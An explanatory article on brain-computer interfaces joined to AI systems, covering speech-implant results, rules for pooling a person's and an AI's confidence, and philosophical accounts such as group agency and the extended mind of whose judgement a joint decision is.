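# Joint decisions by a person and a linked AI system, and when the person should defer

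## What a direct link between a brain and an AI system can carry

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity and turns it into a signal a computer can use. Some BCIs can also stimulate the brain. Engineers built them mainly for people who have lost speech or movement, who mostly use them to talk, type or move a cursor. The computer often runs an AI system that can also finish a half-decoded sentence, warn of a coming seizure, or give its own answer to a question the person is trying to answer. A linked pair is one person and one AI system joined by a direct data link and acting on the same task. What the pair does depends on both members, and it may be something neither would have decided alone. That makes it hard to say when the person should defer to the AI system and who is responsible for the outcome.

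The ambition goes back at least to the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, which proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals and computers would do the routine work. Licklider hoped the partnership would think in ways no human brain had managed by itself.

### Recording and decoding

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, and BCIs differ mainly in how close their sensors get to them. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp. It needs no surgery and tracks changes within milliseconds, but bone and skin weaken the signal, and each electrode picks up the combined activity of a very large number of cells. Electrocorticography (ECoG) places electrodes under the skull, on the surface of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. This gives a much cleaner signal but still can't distinguish individual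 neurons. Microelectrode arrays go into the cortex and record the pulses of single neurons or small groups. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the company Tether Evo, notes that these arrays require brain surgery and that their signal can degrade over months or years as tissue reacts and electrodes fail.

A raw recording of brain signals means little until a decoder, a trained program, estimates from it what the person intends, perceives or is sure of. To train a decoder, researchers need examples where they already know the answer, so they ask the person to attempt particular words or movements while the device records. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, did this with Kenneth Shock, a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that causes gradual paralysis). Shock first spoke the prompted sentences aloud,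 then mouthed them, then only imagined saying them, according to Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026).

The simplest decoders are weighted sums:

$$\hat{y} = Wx + b$$

Here *x* is a list of signal strengths, one or more per electrode, and *ŷ* is the estimate, such as the speed and direction of a cursor. Training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. Speech needs a more elaborate decoder. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one with two stages. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network assigns a probability to each of the 39 sounds of American English. Language models then find the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

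The output is therefore an estimate, based partly on the statistics of English. Khajehnejad and colleagues consider this the central risk of decoding whole words and meanings, because a strong language model can produce fluent text that the brain signals barely constrain. They report a dispute over whether EEG can support open-vocabulary text at all, since some of the apparent success may come from the language model. Even the best implants have this problem to a small degree. Card and colleagues' participant marked the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct. The sentence is grammatical, and a listener could not tell which words were wrong.

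BCIs also differ in what the person has to do. With an active BCI, the person deliberately produces the signal, by trying to speak or by imagining a hand movement. A passive BCI reads a state such as confidence or workload without the person trying to send anything. Stimulating devices instead deliver current to the brain. Valeriani, Santoro and Ienca (2022), in *The present and future of neural interfaces*, observed that few systems both record and stimulate. Their main example of one that does is NeuroPace's responsive neurostimulator for people with epilepsy. It monitors the brain continuously, and when it detects seizure-like activity it delivers small currents to stop or shorten the seizure. The patient takes no part in the individual decisions to stimulate. Several studies that the paper cites found that the device reduced seizures by more than half.

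### Where the AI sits on the link

An AI system can occupy three rather different places on such a link, and they leave the person with different amounts of control.

As an adviser, the AI analyses the brain recording and shows the person a warning or a recommendation. For example, an implant can warn of a likely seizure that the person could not have foreseen unaided. The person then decides whether to sit down, take medication or carry on.

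As a partner in control, the AI helps to finish something the person has begun. For example, the person steers a robot arm towards a cup and the software guides it over the last few centimetres, or the person attempts a sentence and a language model resolves the uncertain words. The person doesn't review the AI's contribution separately before it is combined with their own, so they can object only to the result.

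As a pooler, the AI works out its own answer to the question the person faces, and a rule combines the two answers. The link supplies a measure of the person's confidence, read by a passive BCI. Valeriani and colleagues mention BCIs that decode people's confidence to help groups make better decisions. Adding an AI system to such a group as another member would be a small change, at least technically.

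Pooling answers from a person and an AI system requires knowing how far to trust each. Confidence, the probability that a person or system gives to its own answer being right, is a good guide only when it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answers are right. Answers given 90% confidence, for example, should be right 90% of the time. Suppose a doctor reads 20 X-rays and is 90% confident about each. The doctor is well calibrated at that level if 18 readings are right, but overconfident if only 12 (60%) are. Suppose the doctor gets 12 right, while an AI system gives each of its readings 70% confidence and gets 14 right. The AI is well calibrated and more accurate than the doctor, but a rule that always takes the more confident answer would choose the doctor's reading for every image. The pair would then get 12 right, two fewer than the AI working alone.

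A passive BCI adds a second source of error. The decoder only estimates the doctor's confidence, so the number that reaches the pooler can be wrong because the doctor is overconfident or because the decoder's estimate is inaccurate.

### What the links carry in late 2026

Direct links have carried signals for intended movement the longest, and people with paralysis have used them to move cursors and robot arms. The most striking recent progress has been in speech. Card and colleagues followed a man with ALS who has 256 electrodes in the part of the cortex that controls speech. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) identifies him as Casey Harrell. Over nearly two years, Harrell used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job with its help. He averaged 56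 words per minute, compared with about six using a head-operated mouse.

When Harrell repeated sentences shown on a screen, the latest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. In daily life, Harrell rated 53.3% of 183,060 sentences as fully correct straight away, manually corrected another 12.9%, and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. About one in thirteen was wrong. Part of the gap exists because the daily ratings cover whole sentences, so one wrong word stops a sentence from counting as fully correct, and Harrell often ran several sentences together. Card and colleagues also acknowledge that free conversation is decoded less reliably than prompted text. These results come from one participant, who was wired to a cart of computers through a connector in the skull.

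Other trials aim to eliminate the wires. The Texas company Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the first person to receive its fully implanted device, a Michigan woman in her 60s, had used it to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone. The announcement gives two sentences that the device produced without error but no error rate over a longer stretch, so it shows that the device can work but provides little evidence of how often. In October the US Food and Drug Administration let Paradromics drop its rule that participants live within four hours' drive of a trial site. Neuralink is also running a speech trial, with Shock as the second participant, and acknowledges that speed and accuracy still need work, as Ta Nea reported in March.

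All these systems rely mainly on attempted speech, in which the person tries to move the mouth and throat, even if little sound comes out. Inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, is harder to decode. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from four people with microelectrode arrays in the motor cortex. They found that the same words produced similar patterns in both kinds of speech, but the patterns were weaker in inner speech. Three participants imagined saying sentences the researchers had given them, and a decoder turned these into text in real time. The decoder got 14% to 33% of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26% to 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which only two of the three tried.

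A link can also carry several narrower signals. Passive BCIs can estimate confidence and workload. EEG can detect the brief brain response when someone notices a mistake, which a machine can use as a cue to undo its last action. Implants can detect seizures as they begin, and some estimate the risk of one in advance.

No current link carries a whole opinion, or the reasons for it. Kunz and colleagues came closest to testing this when they asked participants to think about things such as a favourite film quotation, without telling them to put anything into words. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish, and the researchers declined to publish it because they could not say whether it reflected what anyone had been thinking. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow across the whole brain, does somewhat better with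 meaning. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe work that uses it to recover the gist of a story someone is hearing, though this takes hours of recording per person and relies heavily on a language model. A speech implant can transmit an opinion, but, as with a keyboard, only after the person has worked it out and chosen the words. An AI system pooling its answer with a person's may receive "left, fairly sure" but not the argument for going left, so it cannot check that argument.

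Some companies want a much wider channel. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, raised $252 million in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). OpenAI joined the round, and its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives Merge's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". In the same announcement, OpenAI says it expects AI to be able to interpret a person's intent from "limited and noisy signals", which would leave much of the interpreting to the AI. Merge plans to use ultrasound and to "avoid implants into brain tissue", as its blog puts it (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

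These are aims, and by October Merge had still not said publicly what clinical or commercial uses it has in mind, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). One obvious route is functional ultrasound, which Merge's founders worked on at their previous organisation. It detects changes in blood flow, which trail the activity of neurons. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) puts the lag at one to two seconds and places systems that both read and stimulate by ultrasound at the proof-of-concept stage. That lag would matter a great deal in fast tasks such as catching a ball, but little in slower decisions such as weighing an investment.

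### Why experiments with on-screen advice matter here

Only about a hundred people had received an implanted BCI in a clinical trial by October 2026, Infobae reported, at least 21 of them from Neuralink. The speech trials among these test whether the implant restores communication, not how participants weigh an AI system's answer against their own or whether they notice deliberately wrong answers. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied both questions using AI advice on a screen, where they can recruit hundreds of people and control how often the AI is wrong. In either setting, the person has to decide how much weight to give an answer that may be wrong, so the screen experiments are a reasonable place to start, provided one accounts for what a direct link changes.

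A direct link is faster than advice on a monitor, which a person can take a minute to consider or discuss with a colleague. Harrell's words appear on the screen while he is still trying to say them, and the system usually finalizes a sentence within about two seconds. This speed leaves less room for review. Harrell can still correct the text on a screen that Card and colleagues built for him, but a neurostimulator that delivers current in response to a seizure does so without its owner reviewing anything first.

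The other change is that a link can pick up signals the person did not choose to send. Kunz and colleagues asked two participants to count coloured shapes in a grid, without telling them to count in words, and the decoded numbers rose as they counted. They also found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode some inner speech at better than chance. They demonstrated two remedies, which were to train the decoder to ignore inner speech and to keep the system locked until the user silently says a chosen keyword. A keyword lock offers less protection with a passive BCI, because whenever the device is on, its whole function is to pick up signals the person is not trying to send.

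## When a judgement belongs to the pair and to neither member

A shared judgement is a conclusion that guides what a linked pair does and comes from both members' inputs, whether or not either would have reached it alone. Much of what people do with AI systems falls outside this definition. A person who thinks over a seizure warning and then acts on it is taking advice. A person who relies on an implant that stops seizures by itself is delegating, because the device's assessment alone determines what happens. In a compromise, both sides contribute, but neither has to think the result is correct. Two friends who want to spend €20 and €40 on a present can settle on €30 while each still prefers their own figure.

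Advice is the hardest of these to separate from a shared judgement, since the AI's input affects the outcome in both. A person who takes advice weighs the AI's answer, can reject it, and personally holds the conclusion. In a shared judgement, the person's answer and the AI's are combined at least partly outside the person's review, as when a rule pools them. The boundary is blurry. A person who accepts every warning without thinking, for example, has more or less delegated the decision.

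### A well that neither member would drill

Suppose a geologist and an AI system, joined by a direct link, have to decide whether to drill a well. The well will succeed only if there is water below and the rock is soft enough for the rig. The geologist has studied the nearby springs and is 95% confident of water but only 45% confident of soft rock. The AI has analysed a seismic survey and is 45% confident of water and 95% confident of soft rock. If the two conditions are independent, the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.45, or about 43%, by either member's figures. Drilling is worthwhile only if success is more likely than not, so neither would drill.

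*Updating on the Credences of Others*, by Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), defends a simple rule for combining such opinions, which is to multiply the odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 95% is 19 to 1 and 45% is 9 to 11. If one member has confidence *p* and the other has confidence *q*, the combined confidence is:

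$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}$$

Multiplying 19/1 by 9/11 gives odds of about 15.5 to 1 that there is water, or a 94% chance. The chance of soft rock is also 94%. The chance of both is then about 88%, so the pair drills.

| | Water (P) | Soft rock (Q) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geologist alone | 95% | 45% | 43% |
| AI alone | 45% | 95% | 43% |
| Pair, averaging on each premise | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Pair, multiplying odds on each premise | 94% | 94% | 88% |
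| Pair, multiplying odds on the conclusion only | – | – | 36% |

The rule treats 50% as having no opinion, so a member at 45% barely affects the result. The pair therefore nearly adopts the geologist's view on water and the AI's view on rock. If the link carries only each member's confidence in the conclusion, the same rule turns the pair against drilling. Both members lean slightly against it, and the rule counts each view as further evidence for the other, so the pair's confidence falls to 36%.

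Easwaran and colleagues use the word "synergy" for cases where the combined confidence falls outside the range of the original opinions. Their clearest example is two doctors who separately work out the same dose, one with 97% confidence and the other with 96%. Averaging would make the more confident doctor slightly less sure, even though a colleague has just agreed. Multiplying the odds gives over 99.8%, on the grounds that two careful people are unlikely to make the same mistake. In the well example, by contrast, the pooled figures for water and rock both lie within the members' range, and only the conclusion lies outside it.

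The result depends on the members' evidence being independent, their confidence being well calibrated, and the two being equally reliable. Independence may be the hardest condition to satisfy in practice, because people and AI systems often learn from the same sources. If both members had relied on the same survey and each was 80% confident, multiplying their odds would give 94%, even though the pair had no more evidence than either member alone.

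The calculation assumes even prior odds too, meaning that before anyone looked, water was as likely as not, and so was soft rock. Otherwise the pair should divide by the prior odds:

$$\text{combined odds}=\frac{\text{person's odds}\times\text{AI's odds}}{\text{prior odds}}$$

Suppose nine in ten sites in the region have water and nine in ten have soft rock. A member who is only 45% confident of either premise must then have found substantial evidence against it, which the pair should take seriously. The pair's confidence is then 63% in each premise and 40% in the conclusion, so the pair should not drill. Easwaran and colleagues offer their rule only as a useful shortcut, and accept that it can give a wrong answer where a full calculation from the evidence would not.

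The arithmetic does not settle whose judgement the 88% is. If the geologist sees the AI's figures and finds them credible, the geologist can do the same sum, reach 88% and drill with conviction. The AI has then simply given good advice, as colleagues often do. But if the software pools the figures and starts the rig before showing the geologist anything, the geologist's estimate is still 43%, and so is the AI's. Neither of them holds the judgement that started the rig, so it belongs to the pair, if it belongs to anyone.

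### Groups that conclude what no member believes

This problem arose in committees long before AI. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three workers who own a company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do this only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

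| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every worker votes against giving up the pay rise, and each worker's views are consistent, yet a majority accepts each of the reasons for giving it up. If the company votes on the conclusion, it keeps the rise. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it gives up the rise against the view of every member. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, in which a group cannot always follow its members' majority view on every question and remain consistent. Legal scholars had already noticed a narrower version, the doctrinal paradox, in which a court's verdict depends on whether the judges vote on the issues or on the outcome.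 Mongin (2012) insists on distinguishing the two problems.

The well case has the same structure, since pooling on the premises leads to an action that pooling on the conclusion would rule out, but it isn't strictly an instance of the dilemma. List and Pettit deal with yes-or-no judgements and deliberately set degrees of confidence aside. The majority version also needs at least three people, because two members who disagree tie. If the geologist and the AI could answer only yes or no, they would tie on both water and rock, and they would lose the information that one was nearly certain while the other was nearly guessing.

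List and Pettit also prove a general result that does apply to groups of two. No procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike can turn every possible combination of consistent individual judgements into a complete and consistent set of group judgements. A linked pair can avoid this limit by dropping equal treatment. It could let the geologist settle the question of water and the AI the question of rock, which would again lead the pair to drill. Someone has to decide in advance who is the authority on what, and that choice may matter more than anything the members contribute when the decision is made.

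In their later book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group that forms consistent judgements and acts on them can be an agent in its own right. The workers' company helps to show why, because if it votes on the premises, nobody could work out its view of the pay sacrifice from its members' views of it. For a linked pair, the 88% would then be the judgement of a third agent, made up of the geologist and the AI but distinct from both.

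One pooled answer is weak evidence that the pair is a third agent, though. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June. When it decides in September whether to cut other spending, it can't sensibly ignore those promises. A group with a continuing purpose has to keep track of what it has already concluded, and sometimes revise it. A pooler that handles each question separately does neither. A pair that recorded its conclusions and corrected conflicts between them would have a much better claim to be an agent.

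### The navigation team

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes how sailors on a US Navy ship work out where they are. Near land, sailors on each side of the ship sight landmarks through a telescopic instrument and report the bearings by telephone. Another sailor writes the bearings down, and a plotter draws each one as a line on a chart. A single bearing shows only that the ship is somewhere along a line, so the team finds the ship's position from the point where several lines cross. They repeat this every few minutes.

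Hutchins regards the whole navigation team, together with its chart and instruments, as the thing that thinks. Researchers using this approach, known as distributed cognition, follow information from one person or instrument to the next and record how each step changes it. In the most telling episode, the ship's gyrocompass failed on the way into harbour and the team had to do extra sums by hand. Over a few dozen bearings, the sailors settled into an efficient way of dividing the work that none of them had planned.

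The well-drilling pair is easy to describe in these terms. Confidence in P and Q comes from two places, a rule combines it, and a rig starts, without any part of the system having to contain the whole judgement. This description helps find faults, since it would show at once whether the link carried premises or only conclusions. It helps much less in deciding who owns the result. In the navigation team, the plotter usually ends up knowing where the ship is, but Hutchins's analysis would be much the same if nobody did.

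### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts from the individual. The philosopher Brie Gertler points out that its argument has two parts, one about mental processing and a more contentious one about beliefs.

Clark and Chalmers's argument about processing uses Tetris, a computer game in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with a button, including the time to select the button, but about 1,000 milliseconds in the head. Players therefore often press the button to find out whether a shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that its work should count too. Their principle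 is that a process that would count as thinking in the head counts as thinking wherever it happens.

The part about beliefs compares two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What makes something a belief is the role it plays, such as being available when needed and guiding what a person does.
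2. Inga's memory plays that role even when she isn't thinking about the museum, so she already believes that it is on 53rd Street.
3. The address in the notebook plays the same role for Otto.
4. Being inside or outside the skull makes no difference in itself.
5. So Otto also believes that the museum is on 53rd Street before he looks, and his belief lies partly in the notebook.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Clark and Chalmers defend it by listing what makes Otto's case clear. He rarely acts on such matters without consulting the notebook, he can easily get the information, and he automatically endorses what he finds. They add that he consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down, but they are unsure whether a belief requires this.

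An implanted AI system could be constantly available and easy to consult, but the condition that the person automatically endorse its answers raises a problem. In a later version of the conditions, which Adams and Aizawa quote in the chapter discussed below, Clark says that the person should not usually scrutinize the information critically, the way they would another person's opinion. The AI would therefore count as part of a geologist's mind if they accepted all its answers, but not if they checked them carefully. That may be right as an account of minds, but it makes being part of someone's mind a poor sign that the AI deserves their trust.

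Another difficulty is that the geologist has never endorsed the AI's new estimate about the rock, whereas Otto wrote the address down himself. The extended mind thesis therefore fits an AI that retrieves a person's old notes better than one that forms an opinion on a new question.

If the conditions hold, the 88% belongs to the geologist, and the AI is part of the geologist's mind. On the extended mind view, then, one member's mind grows to include the other, so the judgement still doesn't belong to the pair. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's beliefs could lie partly in another thinker, such as a partner in an unusually interdependent couple, but that would still be one person's mind extending into another.

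Clark's 2025 paper *Extending Minds with Generative AI* applies the idea to chatbots. It argues that people are by nature builders of hybrid thinking systems, which combine their brains with outside resources. In an interview that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, Clark says he expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalised AI. For that to happen, the outside information must be "properly integrated with the stuff known by the bio-core", meaning the biological brain. This condition rules out much everyday chatbot use, in which someone asks a question once, reads the answer and forgets it.

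### Connected to a mind, or part of one

The philosophers Adams and Aizawa are the best-known critics of the extended mind. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke that asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answers that it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which means concluding that an object is part of a thinker's mind because it interacts closely with the thinker. They point out that nerves interact closely with muscles but are not part of them.

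Adams and Aizawa say that deciding what belongs to a mind requires knowing what makes a process cognitive. They propose that a cognitive process must involve content that isn't derived from anyone's convention. A stop sign means "stop" only because people have agreed that it does, whereas a thought can be about a tree without any such agreement. The writing in Otto's notebook also gets its meaning from convention. Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond the brain, but think the evidence shows that human minds don't.

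In a reply printed alongside their chapter, Clark points out that a single neuron in the visual cortex doesn't think either, and nobody concludes that it lies outside the mind. A part need not have every property of the whole. The question is whether the notebook is connected in the right way to be part of a system that thinks. When Otto uses it, his brain supplies plenty of underived content. Clark also imagines Martians whose brains store exact images of pages they have seen. These images would surely count as part of a Martian's memory, even though they consist of conventional writing.

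I find this a good answer to the joke about the pencil, though it does not settle which connections are close enough.

Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, warns that arguments from similar function risk "cognitive bloat", in which far too many objects count as parts of minds. Others, including Piredda (2017) in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, still defend the extended mind against the charge of fallacy.

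AI has also weakened one piece of evidence for the opposing view. Adams and Aizawa claim that brains and devices process information differently, and as evidence they list things that brains can do and consumer electronics cannot, including using language, recognising faces in varied conditions and driving cars. Machines can now do all of these. They may still do them very differently from brains, but these examples are no longer evidence of that.

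### Whether the AI holds a judgement at all

The AI in the well example may not actually be confident that the rock is soft, and its 95% figure may be more like a gauge reading. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, take roughly this view of generative AI. They hold that such systems have no purposes or understanding of their own, and that their outputs have a purposeful structure because the systems were trained on what people wrote for their own purposes. Road signs similarly direct traffic without knowing anything about cars.

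This objection doesn't undermine the odds calculation, which treats the AI's figure as evidence. The figure only has to be higher when the rock is soft than when it isn't, and a good gauge's reading could meet that condition. The objection doesn't undermine distributed cognition either, since Hutchins counts charts and compasses as parts of the system. Nor does it undermine the extended mind, because nobody supposes that Otto's notebook believes anything.

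The group agency account is more vulnerable to the objection that an AI never assents to anything, because List and Pettit start from members who each consistently assent to some claims and reject others. If the objection is right, the supposed group is one geologist with an instrument. A defender could reply that assent doesn't require inner experience, only that a system represent the world and act on its representations in pursuit of a goal. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, takes a similarly broad view, treating both organisations and AI systems as non-human agents that pursue goals. Whether an AI can be a member of a group agent is a further question, which the organisers of the Institute for Ethics in AI's July 2025 conference, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, listed for discussion.

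### Midtended cognition

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo propose the term "midtended" for something between an intention that comes from within a person and an extension of the mind into passive objects. They think neither a notebook nor a colleague is a good model for generative AI, because a notebook doesn't produce anything new and a colleague has their own aims.

In their opening example, a speaker calls a philosopher's writing "too…" and can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker gladly adopts it. An AI system could play the colleague's part. They define midtention as occurring when a generative system's contribution becomes part of a person's own intentional making of something, and the person keeps some sense of having authored it.

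They classify cases partly by how finely the person's and the AI's contributions are interleaved. At the coarsest level, the two exchange whole texts or images, which is closer to conversation. Midtended cognition begins at about the level of single words or notes and extends down to movements, such as when a hypothetical smart tennis racket adjusts a player's stroke. At the deepest level, which they call "introtension" and consider still largely out of reach, the AI exchanges signals with neurons through a BCI.

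Today's speech implants don't fit neatly into this scheme. Casey Harrell's implant reads his neurons directly, but its language model contributes at the level of words, which he can accept or correct, so this looks like midtention through a neural link.

However, a sense of authorship is a weak test of whose judgement something is. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo acknowledge that people may adopt an AI's suggestion out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work is worse. They also confine their proposal to making things, such as texts and drawings, which they distinguish from judging and deciding. The proposal is a better description of how a sentence can come from both members than of how a decision to drill can.

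*AI as Part of Self*, a position paper by Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), argues that designers should treat AI as a component of the user's own mind. They want the person and the AI to constrain each other, and warn against "cognitive surrender", in which the person hands over authority without reflection. They suggest measuring the coupling between the two by how much information the person's decisions give about the AI's, and vice versa. A person who copied every answer would score very highly on this measure. Their alternative measure, how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions, would at least expose the copying.

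### Three hard cases

A link could speed up reading and do nothing else, getting the AI's report into the geologist's mind faster than the eyes could. No current device does this, but the case tests the idea that a direct link is special in itself. The geologist still weighs the report and can reject it, so the link only delivers advice faster. Clark and Chalmers give the matching example of Lucy, whose brain has a poor connection to her own memory. Lucy still believes what she remembers, only less efficiently, so the capacity of a connection can't by itself determine what belongs to a mind. Speed could matter indirectly, though. If a hundred reports arrived every minute, the geologist would have to accept them unchecked, and the arrangement would drift towards delegation.

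The accounts disagree more sharply when the person cannot question the AI. This is no problem for the extended mind account, since people don't cross-examine their memories either, but it is a serious defect in a group that has to justify its conclusions. In the well example, the effect depends mostly on which answers the AI withholds. If it gives its confidence in water and in rock but can't explain either figure, the pair can still reach 88%, although the geologist could not defend the AI's half of the case. If it gives only its overall 43%, the pair reaches 36% and leaves the water in the ground, and the geologist has no way of noticing that the missing figures changed the decision.

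Suppose the link fails after the pair has reached 88% but before the rig starts. A geologist who has seen and accepted the AI's figures can carry on, because the judgement is now their own, but one who hasn't is back at 43% and should stop. If the pair counts as a group agent, its recorded decision might stand, as a committee's does when a member leaves the room, but someone would still have to be willing to carry it out.

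The Extended Mind gives a less definite answer. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto keeps his beliefs while he is in the shower without his notebook, because an occasional disconnection does no harm. They concede that it might be a problem if the notebook were often missing when he needed it, and a link that fails just before the person acts is missing when it is needed most. According to New Scientist, Clark also worries that people who extend their minds with online AI services become vulnerable if those services go down.

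Disconnection is more serious when it is permanent. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) consider people who agree before surgery that researchers may remove their implant when a trial ends, and who then come to depend on it. Drawing on the extended mind thesis, Zhao and Lin argue that removal may take away part of the system through which the person acts, so researchers should ask for consent again rather than rely on the original agreement. They limit this argument to cases with evidence that the person depends on the device or experiences it as part of themselves.

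## How linked systems make one decision from two sources

In the well example, software multiplied the geologist's odds by the AI's. Engineers have built working systems around three other rules. Some systems treat the person's answer and the AI's as votes and give more weight to the more confident one. Others add the person's steering command to the AI's many times a second. Speech implants score each candidate sentence on how well it fits the brain signals and how likely it is in English, then pick the sentence with the best total.

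### Voting by confidence

In a confidence-weighted vote, people give their answers by pressing a button, and a passive brain-computer interface estimates how much each answer should count. Poli, Valeriani and Cinel (2014), in *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making*, chose this arrangement because earlier systems, which decoded people's answers from their EEG, were faster than button presses but less accurate. EEG is too noisy to reveal a single decision reliably, but it differs slightly between right and wrong answers. Response times also help, since people usually take longer when they are unsure. Ten participants judged whether two sets of shapes, each shown for about a tenth of a second, were identical. Groups with votes weighted this way were significantly more accurate than groups that used a simple majority.

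Valeriani and Poli (2019), in *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments*, then gave an AI system a vote. Ten participants searched 288 pictures of people walking through a doorway, a quarter of which contained a target face. The AI was an image-recognition network that had learned from about 3 million faces. The vote works as follows:

1. The participant memorises the target face, sees a picture for 300 milliseconds, and clicks one button for "present" or another for "absent".
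2. The BCI analyses a second and a half of EEG from around the click and estimates the probability that the participant was right. Each person has their own decoder, which learns from trials where the researchers know whether the person was right.
3. The network finds the faces in the picture and measures how much each differs from the target. If the closest one differs by less than a set threshold, the network's answer is "present".
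4. A formula turns the network's measurement into a weight between 0 and 1.
5. The computer adds up the weighted votes.

For *m* people and the network, the sum is:

$$\text{total}=w_1d_1+\dots+w_md_m+w_{AI}\,d_{AI}$$

Each *d* is a vote, +1 for "absent" and −1 for "present", and each *w* is that vote's weight. A positive total means "absent" and a negative one means "present". If the total is zero, the computer picks at random.

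Suppose one person clicks "absent" with an estimated confidence of 0.75, while the network answers "present" with a weight of 0.97. The total is 0.75 − 0.97 = −0.22, so the pair answers "present". If a second person also clicks "absent" at 0.75, the total rises to 0.53, so the group answers "absent".

The network's weight depends on how far its measurement lies from the threshold. If *s* is the difference between the closest face and the target, and *t* is the threshold, then:

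$$w_{AI}=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10x}}-1,\qquad x=\begin{cases}(t-s)/t & \text{if } s<t\\ (s-t)/(1-t) & \text{if } s\ge t\end{cases}$$

The threshold between "present" and "absent" averaged 0.526. A face that differs from the target by 0.301 is well below the threshold, so the network answers "present" with a weight of 0.97. At a difference of 0.535, just above the threshold, it answers "absent" with a weight of only 0.09. If the network finds no face, its weight is zero and the people decide alone.

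### What the face-recognition experiment found

The network was more accurate than eight of the ten participants, but it made different mistakes.

| | All images | Target absent | Target present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average participant | 72.3% right | 77.4% right | 56.9% right |
| Network | 84.4% right | 98.6% right | 41.7% right |

The overall figures overstate how well the network detected targets. Three quarters of the pictures did not contain the target, so someone who clicked "absent" every time would have scored 75%, better than the average participant. The network almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed more than half of the targets.

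Valeriani and Poli first set the network's threshold to maximise overall accuracy. When they chose one that balanced misses against false alarms, the network found 48.6% of the targets and its overall accuracy fell to 82.6%. In a search for a dangerous person, a miss could do far more harm than a false alarm, so whoever sets the threshold makes part of the pair's decision in advance.

Valeriani and Poli report that their groups were up to 35% more accurate than the alternatives, which included the average participant. This must be a relative gain, since adding 35 percentage points to the average participant's 72.3% would exceed 100%. A 35% relative gain over that average would be about 98% accuracy. Groups that used both the BCI's weights and the network did best once they included at least three people. In smaller groups, the network helped more than the BCI because it broke ties and was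 usually right. In groups of eight or nine, the network was one vote among many, and the BCI helped more.

Each participant worked alone, and the researchers formed these groups afterwards by combining the recorded votes in every possible way, giving 45 pairs of people, 120 groups of three, and so on. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the combining rule, but it can't show how people would have answered if they had seen the network's vote first.

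The smallest case that Valeriani and Poli tested, one person with the network, is the one that matches a linked pair, and its results are much less impressive. These pairs were significantly more accurate than people alone. However, they were not significantly more accurate than pairs in which the computer ignored confidence and settled every disagreement at random. Random settlement gives an expected accuracy halfway between the two members', or about 78% on average, and the network scored 84.4% by itself. With only ten pairs, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from the weights. Even so, the founding experiment provides no evidence that decoding confidence helps when there is one person and one AI. (Whether any combining rule can be relied on to beat the better member is a separate question.)

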